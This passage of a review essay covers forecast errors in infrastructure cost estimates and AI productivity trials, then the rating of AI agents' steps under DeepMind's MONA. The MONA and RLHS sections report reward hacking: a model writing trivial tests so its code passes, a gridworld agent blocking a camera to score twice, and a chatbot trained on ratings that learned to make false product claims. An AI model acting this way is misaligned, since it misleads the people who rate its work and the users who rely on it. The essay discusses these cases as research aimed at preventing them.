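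The lowest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost. That is about 31 million (1.54 × 20 million), so the typical winning estimate is about 69 million. The project then costs 100 million, an overrun of about 44%, even though the ministry's planners were neither optimistic nor dishonest.

The effect shrinks if the ministry approves more of the projects:

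| Projects approved | Average estimate for approved projects (millions) | Overrun on that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 69 | 44% |
| 2 of 10 | 75 | 34% |
| 5 of 10 | 85 | 17% |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 0% |

If the ministry picked the project with the lowest estimate from each group of ten, nearly every approved project would also go over budget. The lowest estimate is too high only if all ten are, which happens about once in a thousand cases. So the fact that 86% of projects overran is not evidence against selection as the cause.

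The example exaggerates the effect because all the projects have the same true cost, so the ministry's choice depends only on errors in the estimates. If one project cost 50 million and the others 100 million, the cheaper project would usually have the lowest estimate, and the average error of the lowest estimate would be much smaller.

Eliasson and Fosgerau's proof covers any case in which forecasts have some influence on approval. Among projects with the same true value, those approved tend to be the ones whose forecast errors made them look better. Their average error is therefore favorable, even though the errors of the whole group average zero. A stricter approval threshold increases the bias, because a project then needs a larger favorable error to pass.

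To see how large the bias could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. The average overrun was about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% when it was 50%. In a larger pool with a standard deviation of 40%, approving only one project in ten gave overruns of almost 40%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies of real projects ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns as large as most of those on record, though the simulation doesn't show that it did.

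Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 formula corrects this kind of error by moving an estimate toward the average of its class. The ministry's estimates contain no information about which project is cheaper, so their correlation with actual costs is zero. The formula would replace all ten estimates with the class average of 100 million, and the overrun would disappear.

Selection can mislead outsiders as easily as planners. If scores contain random errors, someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten plans by other people will on average be disappointed, even with no stake in any of them. The same holds for a person who scores several steps an AI agent could take and picks the highest-scoring one.

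### Telling selection from optimism

Estimates for rejected projects would help most to settle the dispute. They should also be too low if planners are optimistic, but slightly too high if selection is the whole explanation. In the example with one winner, the other nine estimates average about 103 million for projects that would cost 100 million.

Nobody learns what a rejected project would have cost, but a government could pay independent engineers to estimate the cost of a random sample of rejected projects in enough detail to get reliable figures. It could also look at projects it had to build whatever the estimate, for example because a court ordered them. Those projects should overrun by the usual amount if honest optimism is the cause, but not at all if selection is.

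Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest another test that needs data only from finished projects. If selection is at work, forecasts should be more inflated for projects that turn out to have a low payoff, because those needed a larger error to get approved. This test could detect selection but not rule out optimism, since the same pattern would appear if every forecast were too optimistic by the same amount.

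Selection could also explain the comparisons made by Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo. Railways that compete for grants should overrun more than roads if their promoters lie, but also if planners are honest and the government approves only the proposals that look best. Chemical plants with new processes are harder to estimate than ordinary ones, and larger random errors in the estimates lead to more selection bias. We therefore can't determine from either comparison how much of the overrun is due to deception or inexperience.

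A researcher would need planners' private estimates to identify deception. Old drafts, internal emails and sworn testimony might contain them. The interviews suggest that such estimates exist for at least some projects.

### Swedish projects from first plan to final cost

In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish transport projects through the national investment plan, which the government revises every four years. A project needs separate approvals to enter the plan, to move to late planning and to start construction.

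| Period | Average cost increase | Median cost increase |
|---|---|---|
| First plan to readiness for construction | almost 60% | about 20% |
| Last plan before the go-ahead to final cost | 11% | 4% |
| Go-ahead to final cost | 4% | 1% |

The first row covers projects that entered the plan from 2010 on, and the other two cover 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022. Eliasson adjusted the costs with an index of construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation, so the increases would be somewhat larger if adjusted for general inflation instead.

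The estimates had little bias left by the final go-ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the view that planners always underestimate, and it supports Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's point that most cost growth comes before construction. It also differs from the 2002 study, in which Swedish roads had overrun more than other roads. Either Swedish estimates have improved or the older figures measured overruns from an earlier estimate.

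But the real decision usually comes before the go-ahead. Each revision of the plan usually drops fewer than five projects, and often none, even when costs have risen sharply. Eliasson therefore argues that the government in effect commits itself when a project first enters the plan, based on an early and uncertain estimate. Eliasson sees this lock-in, which the Betuweroute also illustrates, as the root cause of overruns. Once cancellation is unlikely, project managers have less reason to look for a cheaper design, and towns and landowners whose cooperation is essential can demand expensive extras.

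As with the IT projects, early estimates were usually close to the most common outcome, but a few projects that became far more expensive raised the average. Part of the average increase can therefore be explained without optimism.

Eliasson thinks deception by the Swedish Transport Administration is unlikely, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. Outside promoters do have a motive to deceive, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has properly assessed it.

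Eliasson's main remedy is to plan more projects than the country can afford, let them compete until the end and cancel the worst. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that tougher competition increases selection bias when the estimates are uncertain. Competition also gives promoters more reason to understate costs. The proposal makes sense only if the final choice is made when estimates are as good as those available when Swedish projects get the go-ahead, and if someone independent of the promoters checks them.

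### Whether the projects were still worth building

Flyvbjerg and Bester's data suggest that governments approve many projects that cost more than they are worth. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, replies that the published figures can't show this because they give costs and first-year use as percentages of the forecasts, but not the value of the benefits. For example, a bridge can carry fewer cars than expected and still be well worth its cost.

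The average project in the data costs 1.43 times its estimate and delivers 0.83 times its expected benefits. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.72, so a project with these errors is still worthwhile if its forecast benefit-cost ratio was above 1.72. Bus rapid transit, the project type with the largest errors, would need a forecast ratio above about 3.4.

Välilä ran 1,000 simulations, varying the assumed benefits and how heavily future benefits were discounted. The average project had a positive net value in 87.5% of them, and the average bus project in 51%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that a project lasting 25 years has expected first-year benefits of 10% to 50% of its construction cost. At the middle of the ranges, the forecast benefit-cost ratio would be about 3.5, so a project could miss its forecasts by a wide margin and still have a positive net value.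 Välilä notes that large projects can have first-year benefits below 10% of their cost. The simulations also leave out operating and maintenance costs.

Välilä therefore shows that large forecast errors don't prove that a typical project was a mistake, but doesn't show that most projects were worth building. Eliasson and Fosgerau similarly found in simulations that an unreliable ranking can still be useful. Even with large errors, the projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios were much better on average than projects picked at random.

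### The participants' own interests

Flyvbjerg and several coauthors have a professional interest in reference class forecasting. They write about the risk levels their clients choose, and Flyvbjerg helped produce the first British uplifts and supervised the forecast for the Edinburgh tram extension. Much of the database is confidential because the organizations that supplied the figures required it, so critics can't check it project by project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also dismiss the American highway studies partly because state agencies commissioned them, although the British transport ministry had commissioned the 2004 uplifts.

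Their opponents have interests too. Eliasson is a director at the Swedish Transport Administration, according to Linköping University. The agency plans and builds the projects in the 2024 study and helped fund Eliasson's part of the 2013 paper. Välilä works for the European Investment Bank, which lends money for infrastructure. The library record for Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's paper links it to a grant from the Australian Research Council, a public funder with no obvious stake in the answer.

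These interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how the researchers chose the projects in the database or whether Swedish officials had a motive to understate costs. They matter much less for the selection argument, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

The explanations can all be true of the same railway. Its promoters may understate the cost, its engineers may honestly miss some risks, the government may choose it because it looks cheap, and the city may later ask for a larger station. The evidence shows that each of these happens, but not how much of the average overrun each one causes.

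Eliasson thinks we may never be able to divide it, and that this matters little, because a government should reconsider an expensive project whatever made the first estimate too low. That is sensible for a project whose cost has already risen, but less helpful when the government has to decide how far to trust a new estimate.

Raising a budget by a percentage based on past overruns can correct for both the planners' honest optimism and the government's tendency to select projects whose costs were underestimated, if the planners are about as optimistic as before and the government is about as selective. It doesn't help a ministry choose between two railways, because both budgets are raised by the same percentage.

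Deception is harder to correct, because planners who know about the percentage can lower their estimates to offset it. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo therefore recommend changing the incentives as well. They describe a British proposal under which local authorities would pay at least 10% of a project's cost, or 25% for light rail. The authorities would also pay at least half of any cost increase within an agreed risk allowance and all of any increase beyond it.

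The second part is probably more important. A city that pays 10% of a 100 million tunnel still gets 90 million from others, so it has almost as much reason to make the tunnel look cheap as if it paid nothing. If it has to pay for a large overrun itself, a low estimate could cost it much more.

The paper also recommends that private investors provide at least a third of the money without a government guarantee, so that someone with their own money at risk checks the forecast. This check isn't enough on its own, because private investors paid for the Channel Tunnel and still accepted a forecast that was far too low.

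## 2025 to 2026: time forecasts by people using AI and by AI agents

A software developer who works with an AI tool has to forecast both how long a task would take without the tool and how much time the tool will save. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared both forecasts with the outcome in a randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

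### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their own working time and were paid $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to promise an early finish.

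On average, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Their forecasts in minutes show where the error lay:

| | Forecast (minutes) | Actual (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with AI | 87 | about 135 |
| Tasks without AI | 106 | about 101 |

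The actual times follow from the paper's average of 2.0 hours per task and its finding that tasks with AI took 34% longer than tasks without it. The 34% is higher than the 19% from the main analysis, which corrects for the tasks with AI happening to be slightly harder. Forecasts for tasks without AI had almost no bias, which fits Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's finding that people are fairly good at forecasting working time on small software jobs. Forecasts for tasks with AI were more than a third too short, so these developers were optimistic about the tool rather than about their work in general.

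They also had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They had some idea of where AI would help, too. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, and the smaller the forecast saving, the larger the slowdown.

Outsiders' forecasts were further off than the developers'. METR described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists expected AI to cut times by 39% and the machine learning experts by 38%. None of the machine learning experts expected a slowdown. Both groups may well have been taking the outside view, since earlier experiments had found that AI made developers 21% to 56% faster. But those experiments used artificial exercises, which are a poor reference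 class for work on a million lines of code that the developers already know well.

The trial measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much time current tools save. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that the AI in Cursor proposed, and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The trial is still useful as evidence of how wrong the developers were about their own work.

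### Wrong forecasts before the work and wrong beliefs after it

The developers' belief that AI had saved them 20% is a more serious error than forecasting 87 minutes for a task that takes 135. A person who makes that forecast can learn from the result. The developers were wrong about the result, and people base their next forecast on what they think happened last time. If these developers had taken the outside view using their own recollections, they would have forecast almost the same saving again.

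The developers thought their earlier work with AI had gone well, so their error isn't the planning fallacy in the strict sense. It is closer to the faulty memory that Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed, though the developers may have remembered correctly how long each task took. They did each task only once, with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. To notice the slowdown, a developer would have had to compare two small groups of different tasks, about 15 in all, and allow for differences in difficulty.

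The 20% is also a rougher figure than the 19%, because it comes from a single question in the exit survey. The developers answered it with one number for all their tasks, such as 2 for twice as fast or 0.5 for twice as slow.

A wrong belief of this kind can prolong the problem. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism as a likely cause of the slowdown, because the developers were free to stop using the AI if they noticed it was slowing them down. Some may have noticed and not minded. A few found the work less effortful with AI, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

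People can also underestimate how much a tool has helped them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Freelance developers using it completed a standard exercise 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

### Measurements since the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the experiment's data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Developers who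 ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR (2026) gives raw estimates that AI cut times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones developers expected AI to help with most.

That argument depends on developers correctly predicting where AI helps, and some evidence suggests they do. In the first trial, the savings they forecast were a reasonable guide to which tasks went better with AI. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern in the newer data, with a 12% speedup on tasks for which developers had forecast a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall.

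Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median speedup of three times, though they thought AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The two results can both be right because the survey and the trial covered different people and different work, but the survey didn't measure how long tasks took, so its answers can't be checked against actual times.

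*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's latest experiment, a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the more recent Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone used AI, the pilot doesn't measure how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

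Time saved on coding also doesn't bring the completion date forward by the same amount. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but colleagues then took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. A developer who correctly forecasts the time saved on coding could still promise a completion date that is too early.

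### Agents forecasting their own running time

Companies that run AI agents want to know in advance how long a job will take. They can ask the agent, but a language model has no internal clock, and its speed depends on hardware and network delays that it can't observe.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarizing a document. GPT-5's estimates averaged 7.0 times the actual time and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times. The paper's headline result, that estimates are four to seven times too long, describes only these two models. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time.

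In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested much newer agents on longer work. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects, and asked each agent how many minutes it would need for each task. The agent then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical error in either direction | Median running time |
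|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times | 10 minutes |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times | 13 minutes |

A typical error of a factor of three means that a 10-minute job might get a forecast of 30 minutes, or a 30-minute job a forecast of 10. Most of Sol's error is bias, so dividing its forecasts by three would probably help. Dividing Fable's forecasts by 1.3 would help very little, because its errors are large in both directions.

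Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe the overestimates as the reverse of the planning fallacy in people, citing the 1994 study by Buehler and colleagues. That comparison needs some care because the students in that study forecast completion dates days or weeks away, while the agents forecast working time, usually for jobs of a few minutes. People, too, tend to allow too much time for jobs that short. Each agent also made its forecast in a new session, so it had no record of its earlier runs to disregard.

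An agent can be good at keeping to a set time without being good at forecasting. When the researchers told Astra how long to work, it finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. Similarly, most of the students in the 1994 study met their deadlines but missed their own forecasts. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers examined, however, Astra appeared to finish the task early and then ran a command to wait.

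After finishing the work, agents accurately estimated how long it had taken if they could still see the record of the session. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with the full record, and by a factor of 5.4 once the researchers removed timestamps and other clues. The developers in METR's trial would also have needed a written record to estimate their time accurately.

### Whether models repeat human durations

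Garikaparthi suggests that models have learned from their training text how long tasks take people, but have no way of knowing how long they themselves take. Consistent with this, GPT-5's overestimates shrank when it reasoned for longer, from a median of 7.8 times the actual time at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at the highest. An estimate based on how long people take would get closer to the actual time as the model slowed down. But Garikaparthi didn't ask the models how long a person would take, so we can't tell whether those estimates would have matched the ones they gave for themselves.

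In a preliminary study with 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long tasks would take the models themselves and a skilled professional. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Small changes in wording, such as "finish" instead of "complete", changed the estimates by only about 10%. So the models weren't simply repeating human durations.

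They may still have done so for short tasks, where their estimates for themselves and for people were about the same. On long tasks, their estimates for people were roughly ten times as long as those for themselves. In an extreme case, Fable estimated that rebuilding a program called LuaJIT would take itself 8 hours and a person 4,000 hours.

In the same preliminary work, forecasts were closer to the actual times on longer tasks. We would expect this if human durations mainly influenced forecasts for short tasks. A simpler explanation is that the forecasts had to be given as a number of minutes, which may have pushed them up for tasks that take only seconds.

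### How the error changes with task length

OLMo3-7B overestimated the time for easy tasks by a factor of 1.8 on average, but its estimates for the hardest tasks were only 0.39 times the actual time. People often show the same pattern. It probably means very little here, because the model's estimates did not correlate with the actual times.

Two larger models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did something similar in another preliminary study for *AgentTime*. They had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Opus's forecasts looked good because it took 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long. Still, Opus was no better than GPT-5.5 at predicting which programs would take longer.

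The newer agents were much better at this. In the main experiment, when one task took ten times as long as another, Fable 5.1 and Sol typically forecast that it would take about eight times as long, and Astra 13 times. Sol therefore overestimated by a similar factor on short and long tasks. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks, since it is easier to tell an exam question from a research project than to tell which of two programs will take longer to rebuild.

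Agents can also forecast too little time for tasks they get stuck on. Garikaparthi gave GPT-4o six multi-step tasks, such as analyzing data or cleaning up old code. It failed four of them after about ten minutes each, and its forecasts for three of those were too short.

### Errors in opposite directions

The same forecaster can be too pessimistic about how long a piece of work will take and too optimistic about how good the result is. When GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs, it forecast about four times as much time as it needed, but afterwards rated the results about 20 percentage points above their scores on the benchmark's hidden tests. In a later study, Opus 5 usually rated its own work more than ten points too low.

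The direction of the error therefore depends on who is forecasting and what they forecast. We can't infer from agents' long time estimates whether a person who scores an agent's steps will score them too high or too low.

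## 2025 to 2026: people who score an agent's intermediate steps

Some methods for training AI agents rely on a rater to forecast where a step will lead. One is Google DeepMind's MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent learns only from the reward for its present step, but part of that reward is the rater's estimate of how useful the step will be later. MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want.

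### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the reward for its current step plus the rewards it expects later. The agent can therefore learn to take a step that earns little now but leads to a large reward later, even if that reward is undeserved.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Its reward for the code depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged.

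A MONA agent instead learns to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval reward

for the present step alone. The approval reward is the rater's forecast of how much the action will help later. Passing the tests later adds nothing to the reward for writing them, so the agent has no reason to write trivial tests unless the rater approves of them. In the experiment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on tests that the researchers had kept hidden.

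Since training no longer rewards the agent for later results, its foresight has to come from the rater. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the rater's approval exactly equals the future reward the best possible agent would earn, the MONA agent also makes the best possible choices. If approval exactly equals the future reward a skilled person would earn by taking over after this step, the agent does at least as well as that person. Neither proof covers forecasts that are too optimistic.

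MONA also keeps an agent from learning a good strategy if raters can't see why it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably, and don't recommend it for the systems of 2025.

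None of their experiments used human raters. Another language model scored the tests in the programming experiment, and the researchers calculated the approval in a third experiment, a small gridworld.

### Random errors in the rater's foresight

The gridworld has 16 squares, two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a point for each box that goes in, so it can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box.

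Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of every position for an agent that behaves as intended, and used these values as the approval reward. To imitate a rater with poor foresight, they added random errors that followed a bell curve with an average of zero. They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up its rewards. A one-step horizon is MONA, and a horizon of the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning.

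With perfect approval, the MONA agent pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera. With noisier approval, it failed more often and needed a longer horizon to complete the task. When the horizon was too long, it blocked the camera again. But even with large errors in the approval, there was some horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. In one of the noisy settings, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, nearly as much as the reward for a box.

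Agents with no approval reward avoided blocking the camera better than agents with very noisy approval, although both needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Poor foresight in the people who score an agent's steps can therefore make the agent less safe as well as less capable.

Random noise is a poor model of the planning fallacy because it makes scores too low as often as too high, whereas a shared optimistic bias would push all the raters' scores for the same kind of step in the same direction. Averaging the scores would reduce random noise but not a shared bias. If 25 raters score a long plan, each with an independent error of about 2 points, the error of their average is only about 0.4 points. But if teammates all forecast too little time, their average forecast is also too short.

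### What a shared optimistic bias would do

Farquhar and colleagues didn't test a shared bias, so its effects have to be inferred from MONA's formula.

The simplest bias, such as adding 3 points to every score, doesn't change which action has the highest total, so the agent makes the same choices. But ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps, so 3 extra points per step could teach an agent to take more steps than it needs.

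Multiplying every approval score by the same number is harmless only if there is no immediate reward. Suppose one action earns 5 points of immediate reward and 3 of approval, and another earns 2 of immediate reward and 5 of approval. The first has the higher total, 8 to 7. If the rater doubles all approval scores, the second has the higher total, 12 to 11.

The planning fallacy would probably be more harmful than either of these, because a rater who underestimates the chance of setbacks makes a larger error on plans with more steps. Suppose the agent's next action could start either of two plans. Each step has an independent 90% chance of success, and a plan is worth nothing if any step fails.

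| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if every step succeeds | 7 | 10 |
| Number of steps | 2 | 8 |
| Expected value at 90% per step | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Expected value at 98% per step | 6.7 | 8.5 |

Plan A is better because its expected value is 5.7 (7 × 0.9²), while plan B's is 4.3 (10 × 0.9⁸). A rater who assumes each step has a 98% chance of success overrates A by about 19% and B by about 98%, and so gives B the higher score. The agent then learns to start plan B.

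A rater who made a smaller error and assumed that each step succeeds 92% of the time would still have ranked A first, because the two plans are equally good at about 94%. The danger is also smaller than in this example for agents that can notice a failed step and try again.

Training is likely to make the problem worse because it reinforces the actions that raters overrate. This resembles the selection effect in public projects, but a ministry chooses once from a short list, whereas an agent may try thousands of actions and then repeat the kinds that scored best. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of a thousand is on average about twice as large as the largest of ten. An agent can learn more from an error that raters make every time they see a long plan with a confident explanation than from one that a rater makes only once.

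MONA doesn't remove this incentive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still gains from convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

The clearest evidence in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) that training can exploit raters' expectations comes from chatbots that give shopping advice. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings from the end of each conversation, before the customer, played by a second language model, knew whether the product was suitable. As training went on, the ratings rose but the customers' purchases got worse. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution.

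The researchers trained another chatbot on hindsight feedback, in which the simulated customer saw the result of the purchase before giving a rating. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots and rated it twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
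| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

An unsuitable purchase counted as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable product as 1.

Before they knew the outcome, customers were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. Their ratings of the second chatbot hardly changed after they learned it, which suggests they were too optimistic about the chatbot whose training had rewarded it for raising expectations, rather than about advice in general. That fits the concern about training better than it fits the planning fallacy, because the customers had false information and no record of similar purchases to disregard. They were also judging their own purchases rather than someone else's work.

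### Whether a rater resembles a planner or an observer

A rater who didn't write the plan and won't carry it out is much like the observers in Study 5, who expected students to finish later than the students actually did. But a rater can also be in a planner's position, depending on what the developer asks them to forecast.

In the most restrictive version of MONA, raters imagine how they would finish the task themselves and approve a step if it would help them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest versions because the agent gains nothing from a plan that the rater couldn't complete. But raters must forecast their own work from a plan they have just made, which is when people commit the planning fallacy. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right most often, the rater is an observer who predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.

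Other circumstances could also make an observer think more like a planner. Someone who wrote the task probably has a solution in mind, and may give a high score to a step that begins that solution without considering whether the agent can finish it. Someone who has worked with the agent for weeks may want the project to succeed, like the students who became more optimistic after discussing a joint assignment.

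*Confirmation bias* (2025), on human evaluation of AI, notes that evaluators are more likely to defer inappropriately when they think a system knows more than they do. A rater who defers to an agent in this way largely adopts the agent's forecast, along with any bias in it.

A persuasive plan may influence scorers most. The observers in the tax experiment followed the tone of the story they read, even though they knew the researchers had chosen it. Experienced developers also seem to trust agents' plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which these developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

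Farquhar and colleagues would allow an agent to explain its action before the rater scores it, but they warn that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. Because training would then optimize the explanation too, an agent could learn to leave out the ways a plan might fail, and even a rater with no stake in the result could still be too optimistic.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who rate AI agents commit the planning fallacy. The closest studies compare judgments of plans or unfinished work with the eventual results, but the judges weren't asked what they remembered about earlier cases. A strict test would include that question. Researchers could also randomly assign some raters to write the task or read the agent's plan, to see whether this changes the bias.

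### How well people judge plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 math and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. For each question, people saw two plans and chose the one they expected to be more helpful. They then followed one of the two, which the researchers picked at random.

The plan that most people chose was the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People did about equally well whether they happened to get the plan they had chosen or the other one.

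The 52% and 56% may slightly understate how well people judged the plans. Each plan had only about seven users, so the researchers could measure its helpfulness only roughly, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. But this imprecision can't explain why people did no better with their own choice.

Some flaws became visible only when someone carried out the plan. One question was where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, originated. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one person tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer right. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures on the least helpful plans. In most of them, the person or AI agent had carried out a correct step badly. A rater who checks each step for mistakes would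 miss these failures.

GPT-4o, judging as an outsider, picked the more helpful plan for 59% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be less biased, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that. The study also can't show whether people were too optimistic, because they only compared plans and didn't forecast how well either would work.

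### How well models judge unfinished work

Forecasts by AI models do allow a direct measurement of bias. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate the chance that another run of the same model would solve a programming problem. The models gave estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. These are the averages for 100 problems:

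| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models became less confident as the work went on, which reduced their bias. But their confidence fell about as much for runs that succeeded as for runs that failed, so they didn't get much better at telling good work from bad. After seeing the finished code, they scored a successful solution higher than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time.

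In MONA, a bias that depends only on how far the work has progressed would do no harm, because the agent compares actions at the same point in a task. Failing to tell good work from bad is a bigger problem, and asking several models might not fix it. Before the work began, three models all predicted the same result for 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These results don't carry over to every model, since the more recent Opus 5 tended to underrate its own work.

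Developers also train process reward models, which score each step of a solution, often to a math problem. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared these scores with how often a language model reached the right answer when it completed each partly finished solution many times.

The process reward model's scores were usually too high. On a standard set of math problems, overestimates made up 71% to 92% of the total squared error, depending on which model had to finish the solution. On harder competition problems, they made up 97% to 99%. One reason is that the process reward model doesn't consider which model will finish the solution. A weak model may have little chance of finishing a partial solution that a strong one would probably complete. A human rater could make the same mistake by judging a plan without considering the agent's ability.

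*PRMBench* (2025) also reports that many process reward models are biased toward positive scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes high scores for plausible but wrong steps partly to training data in which most steps have positive labels. If optimistic people label the steps, the model will probably learn their optimism too, and a developer can then use that model to score millions of steps.

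### What counts as the outcome of a step

All of these comparisons require judging whether a step was good. This is harder than checking whether a student finished on time, because a good step can be followed by a careless mistake and a bad one by a lucky recovery. Park and colleagues deal with this by completing the same partial solution many times.

Checking whether a step met its formal condition isn't enough either. In an example from *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), a program had to name images that contained certain evidence. It met the condition by naming two images with the wrong evidence, which led to a wrong final answer. The final answer was right when the program reported that no image qualified, even though this violated the condition.

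*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) compares AI judges' opinions about which step mattered with estimates from experiments that intervened on the steps. The two often differed. But the experimental estimates were too uncertain to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so they couldn't show whether the judges were wrong.

### Correcting raters with past outcomes

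A developer could apply reference class forecasting to raters by adjusting each new rating for the typical error in past ratings of similar steps.

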